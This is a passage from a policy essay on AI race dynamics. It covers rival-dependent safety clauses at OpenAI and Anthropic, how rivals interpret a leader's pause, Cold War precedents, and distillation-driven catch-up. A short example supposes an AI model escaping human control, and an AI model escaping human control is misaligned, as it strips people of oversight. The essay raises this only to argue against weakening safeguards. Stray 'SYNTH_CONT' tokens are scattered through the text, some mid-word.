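People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In a regression that included the players' last choices and positions, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. In versions that also let these factors interact, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9.

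The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had chosen safely in the previous round. This effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. In the preregistered type of analysis, neither the opponent's last choice nor the player's position quite reached the usual threshold for significance.

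Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their central findings came from exploratory analyses, and that the links between one round and the next may not be causal. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

The players also saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so nobody had to guess how far ahead they were. The experiment therefore did not test precautionary racing, in which a leader keeps going because it can't see its rival's progress. Its best-supported finding is that people tend to match the risks they see a rival take, which even a leader sure of its lead could do.

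## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for keeping the risks of its strongest models acceptable. The idea dates from 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one. Most of these rules link a company's safeguards to what its own models can do, but a few also depend on what other companies do, because some developers worry about careless rivals.

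OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying its most powerful models, but only in certain competitive situations.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: lowering safeguards | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | That it is making the change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
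| Anthropic: delay while in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Nothing specific to this clause, but it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Anthropic: delay to match careful rivals | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence about all of them | As above | As above |
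| Anthropic: going ahead because rivals already create the risk | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic argues that its own models add relatively little | An account of what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards | As above, plus the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role | The comparison with rivals and how it affected the decision, with possible redactions |

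### OpenAI's permission to relax

OpenAI rates a dangerous capability High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The clause covers both levels. This has mattered more since September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model because of its hacking abilities.

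Even after confirming that a rival's safeguards are weaker, OpenAI may lower its own only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed one but not released it. To confirm the second case, OpenAI would have to know what the rival's internal model can do and how the rival guards it.

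Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, using public evidence of how those companies protect them. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this judgement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review without announcing an adjustment, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

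The clause may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy from September 2023, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it had made this commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

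Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it promises to keep its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they already are. It says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations on its own.

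An appendix still includes a promise to delay, but it applies only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not meet the second condition if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI's help.

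If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models or soon will, Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. The delay then lasts until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

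Neither obligation applies if a rival is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. Anthropic could still choose to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of changes to the policy that version 3.1 had made this clearer. In the current version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

Uncertainty about rivals thus has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has evidence that allows it to relax them, while Anthropic may continue until it has evidence that requires it to delay.

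Anthropic does not say how many months count as "soon" or as a "significant lead". Suppose that "soon" means within six months and "clear evidence" means being 95 per cent sure. In the earlier example of a nine-month lead with a typical error of three months, Anthropic would be only 84 per cent sure that its rival was more than six months behind, so it would not have to delay. To be 95 per cent sure, it would need to expect a lead of about 11 months. In the earlier illustration of two American companies with no public gap, the expected lead was two months, so Anthropic would be 9 per cent sure that its rival was that far behind.

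Having several rivals makes the test even harder to meet. If Anthropic were 95 per cent sure about each of four competitors, and its errors were independent, it would be only 81 per cent sure about all four.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states more generally that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them broadly to models with critical capabilities. It adds that Google DeepMind's own use of them would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The passage appears in both the September 2025 version and version 3.1, from April 2026.

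The passage sets no trigger, standard of evidence or procedure for relaxing a safeguard. A manager could cite it to argue either for persuading rivals to adopt a safeguard or for dropping one that rivals had not adopted. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the framework's new governance section thin and objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

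Meta and xAI have also published and updated safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses them alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Among other faults, they sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to make decisions. A rival that can't tell who at a company could lower its safeguards will also find it hard to predict when that might happen.

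### How one mistake could spread

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a fourth developer, D, all have highly capable models with strong safeguards. D also offers a less restricted version of its model to approved security companies. OpenAI tests that version and mistakes it for the one on general sale. The policies would then allow the following sequence:

1. OpenAI concludes that D has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It announces this and lowers its own safeguards to just above the level it thinks D has.
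2. Anthropic had to match its competitors' safeguards while it had strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. OpenAI's announcement casts doubt on both D and OpenAI, so the obligation lapses. Anthropic releases a model that it would otherwise have delayed.
3. Google DeepMind drops a costly safeguard because it thinks the safeguard does society little good now that others have weakened theirs.
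4. D sees that three rivals have relaxed and does the same. OpenAI's belief about D is now true, so anyone who checks it later will find it confirmed.

Rigorous confirmation could stop the sequence at the first step if it included testing the version on general sale and asking D for its own test results. But OpenAI's framework does not define rigorous confirmation or require anyone outside the company to agree. Two of the three conditions for lowering safeguards would not help either, because OpenAI would use the same mistaken belief to judge the overall risk and to decide what safeguards counted as more protective than D's.

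Because OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, the mistake would spread to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but D would also have a chance to correct it. If D's evidence persuaded OpenAI, it would have to raise its safeguards above D's true level. However, the framework sets no waiting period between the announcement and the change, so the other companies might relax before D could reply. If OpenAI had instead accepted weaker safeguards because of the baseline risk, D might never learn of the mistake.

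Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could stop the second step by refusing to approve the release of Anthropic's model until an independent tester had examined D's. The trust can also request an external review. But Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for release depends largely on the risks that rivals already create, and its duty to match competitors can lapse without any proof that D was careless. The protections that Anthropic promises to maintain regardless of its rivals would limit how far it could relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind's passage contains nothing that would stop the third step.

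The chance of a joint mistake depends on whether each company checks for itself. Suppose each of the three has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging D. If they investigate independently and act only on their own findings, all three will relax by mistake 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³). If the other two always follow whichever company makes the mistake first, that rises to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

Policies that depend on what rivals do can also spread good practice. Under a third commitment in the appendix to its policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. But Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

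### Are the clauses justified?

Anthropic's main argument for its change is that the overall danger depends on all developers. It says that if one company paused while less careful ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would be less able to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

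OpenAI argues that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Safeguards can also take up computing power that a rival without them could use for something else. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

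The argument about baseline risk is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them. But a careless rival does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape human control. Suppose the rival's model has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and causing a disaster, and OpenAI's has an independent 1 per cent chance. The total risk is then about 11 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its own risk also rises to 10 per cent, the total is 19 per cent. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk should rule this out, if the company applies it to each danger separately.

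Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared in April 2025. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework as a whole "isn’t much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance safeguards must provide.

Anthropic has faced a different complaint because it had promised more. The Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. On this view, the change could weaken other companies' policies even if Anthropic never releases a model with weaker safeguards.

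Anthropic partly answers these critics in its policy by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. In his November essay, Amodei also defended what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition does not depend on what rivals do, but it is not among the commitments in the policy's appendix.

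Both companies are looking for ways to rely less on guesses about their rivals. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They acknowledged that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI would struggle to provide the rigorous confirmation its own clause requires.

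## How rivals interpret a visible slowdown

A rival that learns of a slowdown has to guess why the leader slowed down. It may conclude that the leader takes the danger seriously and isn't trying to dominate others, and decide that it can slow down too. Or it may conclude that the leader has technical problems or has lost its nerve, and speed up to overtake it.

A rival can also draw both conclusions at once, because one is about the leader's aims and the other is about the leader's strength. The rival's response then depends on why it was racing. The slowdown removes part of its reason to race if it feared what the leader would do with a long lead, but improves its chances if it was racing to win.

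### Fear of exploitation

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why countries that would all be content with the status quo may still arm against one another. No authority can enforce their agreements, and many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure.

He argued that the strongest force behind this dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't. A state that could survive this can wait to see what the other side does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if it did. Likewise, an AI developer that could tolerate second place can watch a leader's pause for a while before reacting. One that thinks second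 place would be permanent has more reason to take advantage of the pause at once.

Jervis also explained how restraint can backfire. People see a small power's retreat as normal but a great power's as an invitation to attack, so rivals may look harder for signs of weakness in a leading AI developer's pause than in a minor one's. A state that stresses how badly it needs cooperation also gives the other side bargaining power. If a leader announces that its models have become too dangerous to develop further, a rival might demand more chips in return for stopping too. And a state that too readily assumes its opponent is merely frightened may try to conciliate an aggressor, as Britain did with Hitler.

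Jervis (2001) later added, in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, that even if two states were purely defensive, each would suspect that the other's friendly gestures were meant to lull it. Their behaviour would rarely show that they were defensive, since fear and ambition can produce the same hostile acts.

### When a pause is worth faking

A gesture shows good intentions only if someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to make it. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) builds a formal theory of reassurance on such costly signals. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

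An invented example shows how this could work in AI. Suppose the leader from the earlier examples, which expects to be nine months ahead with a typical error of three months, wants only to dominate. If persuading the follower to relax were worth 5 per cent of the value of first place, the leader would fake restraint for up to about four months, the point at which its chance of losing first place reaches 5 per cent. A careful leader would gain the same 5 per cent and also value the extra safety at, say, 15 per cent, so it would accept a 20 per cent chance of losing first place and pause for up to about six and a half months. A five-month pause would therefore convince the follower that the leader is careful, but a three-month pause would not, because a leader that wanted only to dominate would make it too.

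The follower can judge whether a pause is sincere only if it knows roughly how long the lead is. If it wrongly thinks the leader is 15 months ahead, even a six-month pause will seem to carry little risk for the leader, so the follower may suspect that it is fake. Hidden models therefore make a slowdown harder for rivals to interpret, as well as more dangerous for the leader.

The five-month pause is convincing because it gives the follower a real chance to overtake, so a pause that is more reassuring to a frightened rival is also more tempting to an ambitious one. A leader can partly avoid this problem by reassuring rivals without giving up time. It could admit outside inspectors, for example, which would deprive a cheating leader of secrecy but need not shorten an honest leader's lead.

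Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it that one is ready to fight. A public vow to stand firm does a leader no harm if he keeps it, but disarming makes even an honest state more vulnerable, both to the rival it wants to reassure and to others. An American developer that paused to reassure a Chinese one would have the same problem, since it would also lose ground to its American competitors.

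Shifts in power also make restraint harder to interpret. A weak state has good reason to behave well until it becomes strong, so its present restraint reveals little about its later aims. A follower's promise to slow down is therefore less informative than a leader's, because the follower has not yet shown how it would act in the lead. But a leader that expects its next models to be far more powerful could also be holding back only until it has them.

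A rival's interpretation of a slowdown may also depend on how much it already trusts the leader. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on how Americans judged the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Executives who already distrust a leader may similarly explain away a pause that persuades their more trusting colleagues. However, Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for Kydd's model of the security dilemma in a laboratory test, which suggests that reassurance may still work.

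### Paused runs, delayed releases, essays and accidents

Pausing a training run can be a strong signal because the developer gives up progress it needs to dominate. But it gives up that progress only if the run matters and the chips stand idle or do safety work. A developer could stop a run that was going badly, say it was being careful, and move the chips to a more promising one. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a real slowdown.

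A company that delays a release loses revenue, which would hurt a company short of money. But it can keep developing in private, so a developer intent on dominance might delay anyway. The delay could even alarm rivals, because they would infer that the leader has something powerful enough to hold back.

*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, because hostile states must spend resources to hide what they are really doing. The idea seems to fit AI companies well. A public essay takes little effort to write, but a chief executive who wrote about restraint while secretly racing would have to deceive hundreds of employees, some of whom might resign or talk to the press.

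An essay can also commit its author if staff or customers would punish a broken promise. Yoder doubts that this works as well for promises of restraint as for threats, since a hawkish public may not mind when a leader breaks a promise to a rival. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and argues that American policymakers believed such attempts when Soviet leaders risked their own political positions. This suggests that an essay would be more convincing if its author staked his job on it, for instance by asking the board to remove him if the company broke a stated limit.

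If an accident forces a developer to stop, the stop reveals little about its aims, because a reckless developer would have to stop too. It does show that something went wrong. Rivals that use similar methods may learn that they face the same danger, and slow down for their own sake. Others may decide that the leader was careless and treat the accident as an opportunity. An extra month of voluntary testing after the developer could safely restart is better evidence of its aims than the forced stop.

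### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that the habit of matching a rival's moves, which drives an arms race, could also reverse it. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) describes his plan, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in which one side takes a small conciliatory step on its own, invites the other to respond in some way, and takes larger steps if it does.

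GRIT has ten rules. Four of them protect the side that goes first, which must keep its nuclear deterrent and its conventional defences, match the size of its steps to the response, and spread them over different fields and places. The other six are meant to make the steps convincing. The side that goes first must

- make its intention to reduce tension clear, and not mix promises with threats;
- announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy;
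- invite a response without demanding a particular one;
- carry out each step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything;
- continue for a considerable time even without a response; and
- make the steps as clear and as easy to verify as possible.

Osgood warned against starting with a large and sudden concession, because the opponent might take it for a lack of confidence and become more aggressive. He also believed deeds had to clarify words. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) describes a talk at Harvard in which his examples included making America's early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

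An AI leader following these rules might announce a one-month pause, let outsiders check it, and invite its rivals to do something similar. With a nine-month lead and a three-month error, the pause would carry only a 0.4 per cent chance of losing first place. It would also be easy to fake, so the leader would have to repeat it to persuade rivals. But six such pauses without a response would use up as much of the lead as a single six-month pause, raising the chance of losing first place to 16 per cent. The advice to persist therefore suits AI less well than it suited nuclear weapons, because a company that loses first place has no protection like the nuclear deterrent, which could keep a country safe even if it fell behind in other weapons.

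The rule against mixing threats and promises is also hard to follow. Amodei wants developers to slow down and the US to withhold advanced chips from China. There may be good reasons for both, but a Chinese official could see his call for restraint as part of an attempt to keep China behind.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just completed a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by stopping and embarrassed the Americans. The Americans went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

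On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, which opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more at the beginning of November and then stopped too. Neither country is known to have exploded another nuclear weapon for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but he did not resume it.

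The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested a weapon two days later. On 30 October it set off the largest man-made explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy complained of secret Soviet preparations and said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

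Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders saw weakness. In July 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists that testing would resume, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he objected. By his account, Khrushchev replied that policy had to rest on strength because his opponents understood nothing else, and mocked Kennedy's conduct at their summit in Vienna. But the mockery was aimed at Kennedy, who had inherited the moratorium. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to test, including the crisis over Berlin, new weapon designs and France's nuclear tests, which began in 1960.

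The moratorium supports both readings, but at different times. Each country matched the other's restraint when both had recently finished testing and had little to lose by stopping. The moratorium lasted until one of them had more to gain by testing again. The Americans noticed its end almost at once, but they needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests because they had not prepared for them. An AI developer could similarly keep a promise not to train a new model while it collected the data and built the computers to train one later.

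Kennedy tried again in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. Five days later, according to Osgood, Khrushchev welcomed the decision and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. More steps followed, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

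Osgood called this the one real-world test of his strategy and judged it a success, though he was judging his own idea, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had given both sides another reason to reduce tension. The 1963 proposal also had two advantages over a general moratorium. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders, and both could keep testing underground, so neither had to give up its weapons programme.

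### The American renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. It destroyed the stocks over the next few years. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

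The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own secret programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had hidden their programme.

American intelligence may have added to these doubts. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that double agents had given Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. If so, American intelligence undermined a concession that the government had made sincerely.

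The theory of costly signals also helps explain why sceptics could dismiss the renunciation. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so even an aggressive America could have given up its biological ones without weakening its deterrent. The Soviets could not easily confirm that it had done so, because defensive research uses many of the same organisms and laboratories as weapons research, and publicly destroying old stocks did not prove that there were no new ones. If an official thought that an honest America and a dishonest one were equally likely to make the announcement, it gave him no reason to change his mind about which one he faced.

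The Soviet programme probably had other causes besides disbelief. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and some of its scientists wanted money to exploit new discoveries in genetics. Soviet leaders had just signed a treaty forbidding such work, so they may also have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage. The case shows that a rival may not stop even when a renunciation is sincere and confirmed by treaty. It doesn't show that the Soviet programme would have been smaller if the American one had continued.

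### Would rivals race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) claim in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. They argue that a country that races may convince its opponents that hoping for mutual restraint is useless and that they must race to avoid domination. Racing could then create the threat used to justify it.

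Supporters of racing think the opponent's choice is largely fixed, as Amodei did in January 2026. If they are right, a country that slowed down would give up its lead and remove little of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such certainty exists.

They present their argument as a game between two countries and change the payoffs in stages. The numbers below are one country's payoffs.

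| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a country does better by racing whatever its opponent does. In the third, it does better by racing if the opponent races, and equally well either way if the opponent holds back. Restraint becomes the better choice only when cooperation brings benefits and the opponent is likely enough to cooperate. With the final numbers, that means a chance above one in three. The exact numbers should not be given much weight, according to the paper, but the order of the payoffs already shows how much depends on cooperation.

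The claim that a leader's restraint makes rivals less likely to race rests mostly on reasoning. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment offers some support, since players tended to match their opponents' unsafe choices, but the support is limited because players could see those choices. The test moratorium also supports the claim for as long as it lasted, while the Soviet biological programme clearly shows the danger of relying on it. Restraint probably makes some rivals less likely to race, especially those racing out of fear, but there is no good basis for saying by how much. The effect may depend as much on how the leader slows down as on whether it does.

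### Features that reassure and features that tempt

A slowdown reassures rivals most when the leader could obviously have continued. Recent test results showing that it was comfortably ahead would help, because they make it less likely that the leader slowed down because of trouble or exhaustion. A sudden halt after a failed training run or an accident has the opposite effect, especially if the company explains little and leaves rivals to guess the reason.

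The leader can also state in advance how long the slowdown will last, which work will continue and what would make it return to full speed. Otherwise rivals may mistake a planned restart for a betrayal, or a continuing safety project for cheating. These terms will reassure rivals only if someone they trust can check both training and preparations for it. The Soviet Union prepared in secret before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and a count of explosions would not have revealed those preparations.

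The value of staying ready to resume is harder to judge. If a leader can restart within days, rivals gain less by exploiting its pause, but the leader also gives up less by pausing, which makes the pause easier to fake. Staying ready is probably still worthwhile against an ambitious rival, but a leader facing a frightened one might do better to make its restraint harder to reverse, for example by handing some of its computing power to outside safety researchers for a fixed period.

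A follower's reaction to a pause also depends on how far behind it is. A follower two years behind cannot do much with a three-month pause, so the pause is more likely to change its opinion of the leader than its hopes of winning. A follower two months behind may decide to overtake the leader even if it is equally convinced of the leader's good intentions.

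## How fast followers catch up when the leader slows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. "If we slow down by more than this amount," he wrote in a passage that Qian quotes, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. That is true if the follower's speed is fixed, as in the earlier examples, where each month of a pause shortened the lead by a month. But a follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

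### What a follower gains by staying behind

Distillation is probably the most valuable form of drafting, because it replaces a part of training that takes a lot of computing power. American developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so they use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. A follower can train directly on the stronger model's successes. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model.

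Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article that carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

Methods spread as well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough convinces others that the same result is possible and worth the effort. A leader can have this effect just by announcing a result, even if nobody outside can use the model.

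Waiting also makes data cheaper. In an example from ChinaTalk, a developer that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and training environments for a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere.

### The 13-month estimate

The best-known estimate of how much China gains from distillation comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP) and starts from America's 16-fold advantage in computing power. According to ChinaTalk, that figure already includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and IFP converts it into a 13-month lead based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. IFP then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

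That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the measured average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would.

These figures fit a simple rule in which each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months. If *R* is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's, the lead from computing power alone is

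3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

Four times as many chips would cut *R* from 16 to 4 and the lead from 13 months to 6.5.

The rule assumes that the past relationship between computing power and capability will continue, and that both sides use their chips equally well. Chinese companies might get more out of each chip because a shortage has forced them to. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Epoch's Anson Ho. He sees little reason for developers with few chips to find better software faster than developers with many, who can run more experiments.

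The answer also depends on whose chips one counts. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. With that ratio of about 5 to 1, the rule gives a lead of just under eight months, which would leave almost nothing to attribute to distillation. The ratio between the top developers is the better guide to who can train the strongest model, because other companies own much of a country's capacity. Still, it is reasonable to count national capacity instead, and doing so removes most of the effect attributed to distillation.

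The 6.5-month estimate is less certain than the 13-month one, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence for it scarce. In DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples, the student was a small model and the teacher belonged to the same company, which could see all of the teacher's reasoning. A Chinese developer training a large model on Claude's answers has neither advantage. The estimate also supports policies that IFP already favours, namely tighter chip controls and government help against distillation.

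Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. ChinaTalk starts from IFP's figure and adds an allowance for other kinds of drafting. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Accounting for unreleased American models would add two months to both figures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Anthropic, which has campaigned for stricter controls, expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States both stops distillation and closes the loopholes in its chip rules.

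In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that distillation, or training on a frontier model's answers, gives a new model a good start at reasoning. But he denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress or that losing it would slow that progress substantially. Observation can't settle this, because nobody has seen how good the same Chinese models would be without distillation.

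### From a smaller gap to a slower follower

IFP estimates how far behind China would be without distillation. A leader considering a slowdown instead needs to know how much the follower would slow down with it.

If distillation really worked like extra chips, the answer would be not at all. The follower would keep its chips whatever the leader did, and a pause would close the gap month for month. But a student can't copy answers that its teacher doesn't have. It is more realistic to assume that drafting closes a fixed share, *s*, of the distance between what the follower could do alone and what the leader's best released model can do. The follower's speed is then

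*f* = (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *p*,

where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *p* is the speed at which the leader's released models improve.

Suppose drafting closes half the distance, as IFP's figures suggest, and the follower's own research moves as fast as the leader at full speed. The follower then drops to half speed when the leader pauses, so a six-month pause costs the leader three months of its lead. The follower needs 13 months to catch up, as long as it would have needed without distillation. mtslive makes the same point in *America First*, writing that companies that depend on frontier models may be racing to keep up and still be unable to take over the lead if those models stop improving.

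The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions. No one has yet learned all they can from a released model, so a follower could keep learning from it for some months after the leader stopped.

### Three policies compared

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used such estimates to ask whether Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. It concluded that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and could therefore regulate without first getting China to agree. In its view, limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might lengthen it. A government could also combine such limits with release delays.

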